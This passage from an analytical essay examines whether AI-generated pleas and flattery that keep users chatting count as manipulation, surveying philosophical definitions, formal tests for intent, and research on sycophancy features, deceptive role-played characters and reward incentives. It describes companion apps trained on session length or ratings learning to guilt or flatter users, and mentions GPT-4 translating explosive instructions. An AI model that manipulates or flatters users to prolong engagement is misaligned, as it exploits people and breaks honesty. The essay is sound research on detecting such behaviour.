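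The effect of words on a listener may shape a model's output more directly than it would if the model were only repeating common phrases. A manipulative person says what will work on the listener. To predict such a person accurately, a model may have to estimate, in some internal form, which words would work. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model needs some representation of what a character wants in order to continue a story about him. If the model also represents what would keep the other person in the conversation, it produces the plea partly because such pleas tend to make people stay. This would be more plausible if the plea used details that the user had mentioned. But the line in case 2 is a stock phrase, and its frequency is enough to explain why the model produced it.

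Even a direct connection would not settle whether case 2 is manipulation, because a novelist can choose a seducer's lines for their likely effect on the heroine without manipulating the novel's readers. The user in case 2 is somewhere between the heroine and the reader. The character is asking her to stay, but she set up the conversation and typed one side of it. On the stricter reading, then, case 2 is probably not manipulation.

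### Ratings, session length and random text

In case 3, the ratings are another way for flattery's effect on people to shape the output. If flattery became more frequent because it pleased raters, the explanation doesn't need to go back to old love letters.

However, the condition requires a tendency to have the same influence that makes the behaviour manipulative, and the two sentences of the message differ in this respect. Hearing that you are the only one who understands someone is pleasant, and pleasure can raise a rating. Feeling guilty about leaving is less pleasant, and a rating does not record whether the user stayed. The chat model's flattery may therefore satisfy the condition, while its plea satisfies it no better than the base model's does. This assumes that the ratings made flattery more frequent, which only evidence about the training can show.

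Case 4 is more straightforward, because session length rewards the plea for the very thing that makes it objectionable. Suppose that the model answered one farewell in a hundred with a plea before this training, and does so one time in five afterwards. Imitation explains the original rate and the effect on users explains the increase. The relation is now

p = g(f, e),

so if users had been immune to such pleas, the same training text would have produced a different app. The company need not have known about the pleas, any more than the Instagram engineer knew about the propaganda.

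It is still uncertain whether the plea is manipulative, because a user might stay out of guilt, but she might also stay because it amuses her or because she wants to argue with it. If amusement explains the longer sessions, training has selected the plea for an influence that is not manipulative. Session length is therefore not enough to settle the question, and one would also have to know why users stayed.

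A randomly initialised model, whose parameters are still random because training has not begun, is at the other extreme. It gives every token roughly the same probability. The invented message has about 20 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the chance of producing it is about (1/50,000)²⁰, or one in 10⁹⁴. If it did appear, it could make a reader feel as guilty as any other copy would. Without the explanation condition, it would count as manipulation under Wood's and Barnhill's definitions. The condition excludes it along with the mud, because people's reactions to such words do not help explain why they appeared. Whether a base model's message is manipulation is open to argument because that message does have some connection with how earlier readers reacted.

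### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Michael Klenk defines manipulation in terms of indifference instead of intent. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) says that influence is manipulative when it is aimed at a particular goal and the means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. To reveal reasons is to show people why they should do, believe or feel something. A manipulator can still offer good reasons. Klenk takes up Moti Gorin's example of a politician who uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win votes. She would use something else if it worked better, and Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters.

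On this view, the wording of a message cannot show whether it is manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. To tell which, one has to know why the source used these words.

Requiring a goal excludes accidental influence, such as the intimidating effect of a very tall person. But a goal need not be an intention. Klenk thinks a function is enough, and that one can find it by asking what explains a design. For example, making a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) applies this to YouTube's recommendations. Saying that the system wants people to watch for longer is a metaphor, but it is based on what the system optimises.

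A base model's function, as far as its training goes, is to predict text. In 2024 Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards any other goal. Klenk expected manipulation without intent to become a problem when companies trained them to influence users, for example to increase sales. This description fits a base model well, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. The description implies that the message in case 2 lacks the purpose needed to count as manipulation.

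In the same paper, however, Klenk counts it as an advantage of the indifference view that it covers manipulation by "stochastic parrots", systems that put words together according to probability. Klenk compares these systems with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. But the bullshitter is trying to make an impression on people, and a base model need not be. A base model may be as indifferent to reasons as the bullshitter is, but the mud is indifferent to them too. If indifference were enough, almost everything a base model wrote to anyone would be manipulative, and Klenk acknowledges the risk that the view will classify all generative AI as manipulative.

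A base model can also acquire a function from its users. Klenk allows that even a simple artefact can have a goal because of how people plan to use it. If a swindler uses a base model to write to lonely people, its messages have the function of keeping them in the conversation. The user in case 2 only wants a believable reply from a friend. Two copies of the same model may receive different verdicts depending on who uses them, which seems right for a tool.

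Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. When someone is leaving, a program with that aim might say goodbye, or warn that an unfinished form will not save automatically. The plea is very different, which points to indifference in cases 3 and 4. The comparison gives the same result in case 2, so it cannot replace the question about purpose.

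The function of the chat model in case 3 is to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters reward clear and accurate explanations, the aim of revealing reasons partly explains how the model writes, but it hardly explains a plea for the user to stay. The plea serves the model's function only if ratings encouraged it.

Case 4 clearly counts as manipulation on Klenk's view, but the view may be too broad. An app trained only on session length would also manipulate its users by telling them a good joke or giving them a true and useful answer, if it did so because this keeps people talking. Wearing smart clothes to a job interview seems to count too, since the candidate chooses them for their effect. Klenk accepts that the view needs a fuller account of what it means to reveal reasons.

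In an earlier paper, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk separates the question of who manipulates from that of who has been manipulated. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, whatever the capacities of the thing that influenced her. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. If a bad dream had given Othello the same belief, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. The base model's message resembles the dream if the user knows what she is talking to. If a company had told her that she was talking to a person, that lie would be an injustice. If it helped to explain why she stayed, her behaviour would be manipulated, even though the model had no goal of influencing her.

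### Positions on which the word matters less

Some philosophers avoid a strict verdict on machines by treating the word "manipulative" as loose talk. People say that a washing machine is playing pranks without believing it. Pepp and colleagues suggest that calling an algorithm manipulative may similarly help people predict what it will do, or criticise its developers and think about regulation. They leave open the possibility that such talk does not help and that people should drop it.

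The word "manipulative" is much more useful for predicting behavior in case 4 than in case 2. Calling the companion app manipulative leads people to expect that it will have other ways of keeping users who ignore a plea. That expectation would often be wrong for a base model. If the user types another firm goodbye, the most likely continuation may be that the friend says goodbye too.

Sven Nyholm (2022) calls what technologies do "manipulation-like" influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to hold that manipulation in the full sense requires intent while still recognising the resemblance. The phrase avoids attributing intentions to a program, but it needs a limit. The streak of mud gave Jane a false belief and an unwarranted fear, and if that is enough resemblance, the mud's influence was manipulation-like too. Someone who uses the phrase still has to decide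 whether case 2 resembles manipulation more than the mud does, and the explanation condition is one way to decide.

Another approach is to redefine manipulation for a purpose. Pepp and colleagues offer their condition partly as a concept that would serve people better, even if it does not match current usage. Klenk considers whether there can be moral reasons to choose a definition, for instance that calling an application manipulative would bring it under public scrutiny. Someone who wants to protect lonely users may prefer Wood's definition, since it covers a harmful reply from any source, while someone looking for systems that will keep producing such replies may prefer the explanation condition. Blame usually depends on what a person meant or neglected. The danger is that people will call a system manipulative under a broad definition and then blame its developers as if the word had its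 narrow meaning.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats the word as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria none of which is necessary. The more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case. He lists ten:

- the kind of intention
- the intensity of the intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
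- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- a low expectation of influence in the situation

A calculating person in case 1 could meet nearly all of them. In case 2 there is no intention to influence the user, no benefit to an influencer and no plan, and the user asked for a friend's reply. The main features left are the appeal to pity and its effect on her. The companion app is much closer to the typical case. Its replies benefit the company, they may exploit loneliness, and users may not know that the company trained it on session length. The chat model is somewhere in between, depending on what effect the ratings had.

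This ordering seems right, but it does not show where manipulation begins. Cohen thinks there is no sharp boundary. He also denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because non-rational influence, such as putting an insecure person at ease, helps people get along. On his account, someone who agrees that a message is manipulative must still ask whether anything is wrong with it.

Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that being manipulative does not in itself make influence wrong. Parmer (2024) sets out Gibert's view in *Manipulation in Work and Play* in order to criticise it. Gibert gives examples of influence that makes people reason worse but, she thinks, does not wrong them. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap, and a basketball player taunts an opponent into taking risky shots. Gibert concludes that manipulation is wrong only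 when it infringes some other right against interference. On this view, one can ask whether the influence infringes such a right without first defining manipulation.

Gibert's abstract, which the German website Soziopolis reproduces, refers to rights against "other people's interference". In case 2 nobody else is interfering with the user, so it is hard to see whose act could have infringed such a right. In case 4 the company is interfering, but Gibert's view does not settle whether users have a right against this sort of pressure because, as Parmer points out, she offers no general theory of these rights.

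Parmer also doubts that anyone can avoid defining manipulation, because one of the rights in dispute may be a right not to be manipulated. In Gibert's example, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert argues that this is wrong because it violates a right not to be misled. Parmer finds it hard to see how a theory could forbid misleading people but permit manipulating them.

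Barnhill has since made a more modest proposal, which Jongepier and Klenk report in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. She advises working out what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether influence of that form is a problem. The concerns about the invented message vary with its source. In case 1 people may suspect insincerity, and in case 4 they may object that a company profits from guilt. In case 2 the most likely worry is that a reader will feel obliged to someone who does not exist. Her advice works well for a single message. Cardiff University argues for keeping the general label as well, because there are too many instances of influence for regulators to assess one at a time.

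### Verdicts by account and case

The table assumes that the reader stays online out of guilt that she would reject on reflection, and that staying is against her interest. The rows for Wood and Barnhill show the results of applying their definitions without the explanation condition.

| Account | Case 1: person | Case 2: base model | Case 3: chat model | Case 4: companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
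| Wood | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Barnhill | Manipulation, if the guilt is excessive | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Pepp and colleagues | Manipulation, if the guilt is excessive | Probably not, though a literal reading allows it | The flattery, if ratings rewarded it; the plea is doubtful | Manipulation, if training favoured pleas because guilt kept users there |
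| Klenk | Manipulation, unless he aims to show the listener a reason to stay | Not manipulation, unless someone uses the model to influence her | Manipulation, if the message serves to win ratings | Manipulation |
| Nyholm | Manipulation, if he intends it | At most manipulation-like | Manipulation-like, if ratings encouraged it | Manipulation-like |
| Cohen | Close to typical, if he is calculating | Far from typical | In between | Fairly close to typical |
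| Gibert | Wrong if it infringes a right, such as the right not to be misled | No wrong, since nobody else interferes | Depends on the user's rights against the company | Depends on the user's rights against the company |

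## Testing a model for intent

Under the definitions that require intent, whether the base model's message was manipulative depended on the intentions of the model's developers and user, none of whom wanted to keep anyone in the chat. The model itself might still intend something. Researchers have proposed several tests for intent in programs, most of them adapted from accounts of human intention. A language model complicates these tests because it may be writing the words of a character who has intentions, a problem that rarely arises with people.

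### Why intent is hard to include and hard to leave out

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues, sorts ideas of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm is the main reason to worry about manipulation, but people disagree about which influences are harmful.

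Intent is a separate axis from incentive because a system can have an incentive and never act on it, for instance if its training was too short or it had too little data to discover what works on people. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This is a weaker condition than choosing an act in order to bring about a result, because it requires only that an observer can see the system that way. Carroll and colleagues make no claim about machine minds, and they hold designers responsible for safety whatever the system intends.

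Both requiring intent for manipulation and leaving it out seem to cause difficulties. Researchers do not agree on how to measure a program's intent or on how much of it would be enough, so designers can hardly use it as a target. Manipulation could instead be defined without intent, as covert and harmful behaviour that training rewards. But some systems learn by exploring, which means trying actions at random to see what happens. A companion app that learns this way might use a harmful trick on a user once, by chance, and this definition would count it as manipulation, although it looks like an accident.

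Pepp and colleagues' explanation condition excludes this first random trick without measuring intent, because no earlier effect on users explains the trick. But anyone who thinks manipulation requires intent still has to measure intent, and so does anyone who wants to predict what a system will try next on a user who resists.

### Formal tests

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to the results of its actions and by its utilities, which are numbers for how good each result is for it. An agent performs an action intentionally if it could have done something else and no alternative had a higher expected utility. This excludes an epileptic seizure, since the person could not have done otherwise. The definition does not show what an action was for. To find that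 out, one asks whether the agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to the result.

Suppose a chat program can either flatter a user or answer her plainly. Flattery gives a 0.8 chance that she stays, and a plain answer gives 0.3. Her staying is worth 10 to the program, and flattery costs it 1. The expected utilities are

flattery: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

plain answer: 0.3 × 10 = 3

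so the program flatters her. Now suppose she is certain to stay whatever it does:

flattery: 10 − 1 = 9

plain answer: 10

The program would now answer plainly. Flattery was worth its penalty only because it made her more likely to stay, so the program chose it in order to keep her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's exact definition fixes the result a little differently. It gives the plain answer the same 0.8 chance of her staying as flattery, which makes the plain answer worth 8 against flattery's 7 and leads to the same verdict.

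A program can also have two reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple test fixes only one result at a time, so it implies that he intended neither death. To avoid this, they allow results to be fixed together and look for the smallest set that would make the agent act differently.

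This matters when a chat model is rewarded directly for praising the user. Suppose praise also earns a better rating, worth 2, so that flattery is worth 9. Giving the plain answer the same chance of keeping the user raises its value only to 8, and giving it the better rating raises its value only to 5. With both, the plain answer is worth 10, and the model would switch to it. The model therefore flatters both to keep the user and to please her.

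Their definition of intending a particular outcome requires that outcome to be the best possible one for the agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this has an odd consequence. Suppose a video recommender does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Under that definition, the only outcome it intends is that people watch while asleep. Ward and colleagues instead define what an agent intends in particular circumstances. Suppose that of ten users, three would stay whatever the chat program wrote, five would stay only if flattered, and two would leave anyway. This gives the same chances of staying as before, 0.8 with flattery and 0.3 without. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the program intentionally keeps the five but not the three.

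Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law, mainly in Britain and the United States. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that the agent judged some other available action less likely to cause the result. Ashton argues that courts already reason this way, since someone who knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them. Under this definition, the chat program implicitly aims to keep the user, because it could have given a plain answer that was less likely to keep her.

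The standard for an implicit aim is perhaps too easy to meet. Good answers keep people in a conversation longer than bad ones, so a program that foresaw this would count as intending to keep its users merely by answering well. The test that holds the result fixed avoids this problem. If the program would give the same good answer to a user who was certain to stay, it did not give the answer to keep her. Ashton's conditions do handle exploration sensibly, because an algorithm that acts at random to find out what happens can hardly intend what happens.

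All these definitions depend on what the agent wants and believes. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, an agent can intentionally cause a result only if its action affects the result and the result affects its utility. If the base model's utility is its training objective, the model in case 2 does not intend to keep the user talking, because accurate prediction scores the same whether the user stays or leaves. In case 4, the reward is session length, which increases when the user stays, so this argument does not rule out intent.

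However, a system does not always pursue what training rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they later put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training on levels with coins in many places produced an agent that went for the coin. One therefore cannot infer a system's aim from its reward, and a base model might in principle have acquired some aim besides prediction. Checking this requires testing its behaviour.

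### From adaptation to a test for a base model

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned its customers had become more price-sensitive.

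A thermostat is a less clear case. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that made it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues think the same is true of most systems that learn by reinforcement, because their behaviour is fixed once training ends. The companion app together with its training is therefore an agent, but without further training the app might keep pleading with users who had come to hate it.

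*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this approach because one can draw the same situation as a causal model with or without separate variables for the rules that govern each part. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. The paper also describes the procedure as theoretical rather than practical.

One can try a simpler test on a language model, because its output depends on the prompt even though its parameters stay fixed after training. Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a chat model from OpenAI, by changing a prompt so that the outcome they suspected it of intending was already guaranteed. They took a change in the answer's meaning as evidence of intent. In one case, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 advised the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that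 an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it had intended the user to get medical help.

In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, GPT-4 kept hinting, so it had not intended the user to say "apple".

One can test the base model in case 2 in a similar way:

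1. Write the opening of a chat between two friends, ending where one of them says it is time to go.
2. Make several versions of the prompt that differ only in a line about how the listener responds to flattery.
3. Let the model continue each version a few hundred times, and have people who do not know which version they are reading mark the replies that flatter.
4. Compare the rates. Include a version with an irrelevant change, such as the name of the listener's favourite band, to learn how much any edit shifts the text.

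The table extends the worked example to three kinds of listener. In the last row, flattery cuts the chance of staying to 0.1.

| What the prompt reveals about the listener | Value of flattery | Value of a plain answer | A speaker who wants the listener to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 7 | 3 | Flatters |
| Will stay whatever anyone says | 9 | 10 | Answers plainly |
| Leaves sooner when flattered | 0 | 3 | Answers plainly |

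Someone who flattered everyone out of habit would do so equally in all three versions. The middle row is useless for testing the plea in the invented message, because any speaker would drop "If you leave now" once the listener had agreed to stay. The useful comparison for the plea is between a listener who gives in to guilt and one whom guilt annoys.

### How the test misleads

Suppose the base model flatters often in the first version and rarely in the other two. An agent that wanted to keep the listener would adapt in this way, but the base model would also do so just by accurately predicting what a person would say. It learned from novels, letters and chats in which people stop flattering when it does not work.

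The problem is worse if the speaker in the prompt is a schemer. For example, the prompt might be a page of a novel in which Mara will do anything to stop Tom from leaving and knows that he can't stand compliments. A good continuation has her try guilt instead of flattery. If someone rewrites the page so that Mara wants to be rid of Tom, the same model should write lines that would drive him away. In both versions the text adapts to Tom to serve an aim, but the aim is Mara's, and the person who wrote the prompt chose it.

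A test for an aim of the model's own has to vary the character the model plays as well as the listener. If every character, from a devoted friend to someone writing a resignation letter, tended to hold on to the listener more than such speakers do in the training text, that tendency would be hard to attribute to the characters.

*ANIMASK* (2026) separates models from characters in roughly this way. Researchers turned books and scripts into simulated story worlds and had six models play the characters in 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the character description. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. The models' own tendencies evidently affect how they play characters, although this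 caution would make a character who is a pleading friend less insistent. A consistent tendency like this could also be a trait with no aim behind it.

Changing a prompt to test for intent can also change other things that affect the model's response. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied naively, their definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. They offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it never intended to teach the user how to make it. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been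 intentional.

The test can also miss an intention. In the worked example, the program drops flattery for a user who is certain to stay because flattery lowers its payoff by 1. Without that penalty, both replies would be worth 10 and the program would have no reason to change. Ward and colleagues prove that adaptation and intent coincide for an agent that always finds its best action and departs from its alternative only when it strictly gains by doing so, but a language model need not be such an agent. Flattery carries almost no penalty for a language model. If it goes on flattering a user who has promised to stay, it may be acting from habit, or it may have intended to keep her and had no reason to stop.

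*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that many combinations of beliefs and goals predict the same behaviour, and that there is no fact about which combination a system really has. With people, the most convincing evidence of deceit is an action that contradicts what they say they believe. A model that only chats has no actions apart from its words, so the paper suggests studying models that can act, such as coding agents. A companion app that could send notifications would offer similar evidence. If it claimed to be happy for a user to go and then scheduled six messages to bring her back, an observer could compare those messages with the claim.

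### A model and its characters

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model sometimes forms partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations shape what it writes.

In a small experiment, Andreas made up an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some another, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. A small network learned to predict the articles without being told which kind of author wrote each one. Afterwards, a simple readout of its internal state partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

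Andreas denies that such a network as a whole has an intention to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. But given the right internal state, it writes as someone with consistent beliefs would. Something similar happened with real text in 2017, when researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and one unit in it came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

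Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, take the separation between model and character further by describing the base model, together with the procedure that draws words from it, as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. On their account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones, and it does not play characters for its own ends.

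They support this with the game of twenty questions. The person answering thinks of an object and keeps to it. A chatbot told to think of an object does not normally settle on one, but gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

One can also regenerate the friend's reply in case 2. In one version the friend pleads, in another he says good night, and in a third he sends a joke. A lonely person who had decided to keep the listener from leaving would not usually become indifferent if one could replay the moment. Before the model writes the reply, the conversation fits many possible friends, only some of whom want the listener to stay. Once the transcript includes the plea, fewer of them fit, and the model will probably write the next reply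 as someone lonely.

Shanahan and colleagues use a form of adaptation to recognise deceptive characters. Suppose someone prompts a base model to sell overpriced cars by misleading buyers. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A model that plays a dishonest dealer well will lie to each buyer about the fact they don't know, and one person can expose the lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a deceiver, not that it intends to deceive.

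The separation between the simulator and its characters has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. If a character persuades a user to send real money to a real bank account, it is little consolation to her that the model was only playing a role. This is a reason not to treat role-play as harmless, but it leaves open who has the intention. The proponents' account concerns base models, and they allow that reinforcement learning may begin to break down the separation.

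Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that some philosophers now argue that language models, or something associated with them, really have beliefs and desires, because attributing these states has proved so useful for predicting the models. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. An interpretationist could agree that the base model has no desires, because its behaviour varies so much from one prompt to the next, and still attribute desires to something that behaves consistently.

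An intention could belong to several things, including the model as it runs in one conversation and the persona it adopts there. Jonathan Birch has objected that nothing lasting connects the steps of a conversation except the transcript and the similar parameters applied at each step. If so, an intention could hardly persist from the first word of a plea to the last. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores internal results from every earlier token and uses them to predict the next. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, a prediction that follows 100 tokens draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results. The reply shows that information beyond the words themselves can persist and could include an intention, but not that it does.

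*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), by contrast, holds that models process symbols by learned statistical rules and have no intentional states of their own, and that even models trained to reason before they answer select statistically and do not deliberate. If this is right, the intentions of a character the model plays are no more real than those of a character in a novel. But drawing a word from a set of probabilities is only the last step. Those probabilities may or may not depend on an internal estimate of what would make the listener stay, and describing how the model draws the word does not show whether they do.

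Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the character has aims. On one view, which they illustrate with a monster wearing a mask, the model plays the helpful assistant for reasons of its own. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is a person in that simulation. They are unsure how fully the character explains an assistant's behavior.

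### Evidence from inside models

A model's written reasoning can look like direct evidence of a plan. In another version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and its behaviour matched this plan, since it moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey".

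A model's statement of intent can also be part of the role it is playing. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. A machine obsessed with paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal. The model probably wrote a secret that an AI in a story would have. Likewise, a base model that wrote "I must make her feel guilty" before a friend's plea might only be writing the friend's thoughts.

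Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. They look for a pattern that tracks some concept, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits and might help developers control personality changes, such as a model becoming sycophantic toward users.

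*The Assistant Axis* covers a much wider range of characters. Researchers prompted three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, including an editor and a jester. They used 240 questions written to bring out differences in character, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They computed a pattern for each role from the model's activations and found where its default Assistant lay among these patterns.

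Marks and colleagues report a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found internal features for sycophancy that were strongly active on training text where people are sycophantic. When they injected these features into the activations, the assistant became sycophantic too. A chat model therefore seems to represent its own flattery with the same features it uses for flattery by people in its training text.

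These findings support the idea that a model represents the character it plays and that this representation controls its behaviour. They do not show that the character aims at anything, because a sycophancy feature represents a manner of behaving, and a person can have a flattering manner without wanting anything from it. Evidence of intent would have to show that the character aims at some effect on the listener.

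*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined six models from four families and found that they represent what the sender of a message is trying to accomplish, even when the sender never states it. This ability comes from the initial training on text. But the models acted on these representations less reliably, and how reliably varied from model to model. The intent they represented was the sender's, so finding it inside a model does not show that the model shares it. And since a model may represent an intent without acting on it, researchers have to alter the representation to learn whether it affects the reply.

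Researchers could apply this to the invented message by combining it with the test that fixes the result. They would look for a pattern that tracks whether the listener is going to stay, push it towards certainty without changing the prompt, and see whether flattery became rarer. Leaving the prompt alone would avoid the problem with the C-4 prompt, where the added sentence may have changed the model's priorities. If flattery did become rarer, the reply would depend on a prediction about the listener, which is much closer to planning than a sycophantic manner is. In a base model, though, the prediction might still be part of working out what Mara would do.

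### Whose intent the message could express

The test needs no interpretation for the person in case 1. He intended to keep the listener if he would not have written that way to someone who never responds to guilt. A lonely man who would have written the same thing anyway, because it was true and he wanted to say it, did not write it for its effect.

In case 2, adaptation can show at most that the friend in the transcript wants company. That friend exists only in that conversation, and the model would as readily have written one who was glad to get some sleep. Under a definition that requires intent, the base model is therefore not a manipulator unless some aim persists when the speakers change. The friend may well be manipulating the other character in the chat, whose lines the user typed.

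The chat model in case 3 plays much the same character in every conversation, which makes it more reasonable to describe the character's aims as the model's. If it pleads with users who never asked it to play a lonely friend, and changes tactics according to what works on each of them, it behaves like someone who wants them to stay. Whether we attribute that wish to the model or to the character makes little difference to predicting what it will do. If it sends the same plea to everyone, including people who have just explained that guilt makes them leave, the plea is more probably a habit.

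The companion app in case 4 might fail the test in that way. Training on session length could have made the plea a fixed response because it works on most users, without teaching the app to estimate what works on a particular user. The plea would then not be manipulation under a definition that requires the app itself to intend the influence, though it could still meet the explanation condition.

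## Finding out whether imitation or reward produced the behaviour

A companion app that pleads with everyone who says goodbye may have copied the habit from human writing, or its training may have made pleas more frequent because they kept people talking. The explanation condition, that a behaviour occurs partly because of its influence on people, can be met in one case and not the other. To find out which happened, one can work out what each stage of training rewards, then compare the model's behaviour before and after that stage.

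### The path from a reply to its reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses what training rewards with causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its utility (the quantity that training tries to increase) and nodes for other relevant factors. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In one example, a program recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility.

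Everitt and colleagues say that the program has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if influencing them is a means of getting more clicks. To define this exactly, they imagine that the program shows its usual posts, but that the user holds the opinions she would have held after seeing some other posts, d. The incentive exists if, for every best strategy the program could follow, some choice of d changes the expected number of clicks:

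E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the number of clicks, X is the user's opinions, and X_d is the opinions she would have after decision d. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when it contains a path from the decision through X to the utility. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. Whether it exists and how strong it is depend on quantities the diagram leaves out.

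In a diagram of next-word prediction, the decision is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and the utility is its score for the token that actually came next. Arrows run to the score from the probabilities and from the text. The text existed before training began, so the model cannot alter it. No reader appears in the diagram. If the finished model later writes a plea that makes a reader feel guilty, no arrow leads from her guilt back to the score.

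When a model is trained on ratings, its reply affects what the user feels and believes, which affects her rating, and the rating determines the reward. Training on session length also rewards a reply through its effect on the user, because the guilt or amusement it causes can keep her in the conversation longer.

RLHF usually adds a reward model, which complicates the diagram. While the chat model trains, the reward model scores its replies and no person reads them. The diagram has a path through a human reader only if it covers the whole cycle, including the raters. This gives users little protection, because if raters enjoyed flattery, the reward model has learned to score it highly and rewards the chat model for it even when no one is reading.

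### Training on logged conversations

Companies also store conversations and use them as training text. Training the next version of a model only to predict these logs looks like pure imitation. But the logs contain the earlier version's replies and what users did after reading them, so if a company chooses logs based on how users reacted, those reactions can still influence what the new model learns.

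Suppose an app answers one farewell in ten with a plea, and 40% of users stay after a plea while 10% stay after any other reply. Of 1,000 farewells, 100 receive a plea, and 40 of those users stay. Of the other 900 users, 90 stay. If the company trains its next model only on the conversations that continued, because it assumes long conversations are good ones, a plea follows 40 of the 130 farewells in the new training text. A model that imitates this text perfectly will answer about 31% of farewells with a plea. If the company repeats the process twice, the rate rises to 64% and then to 88%.

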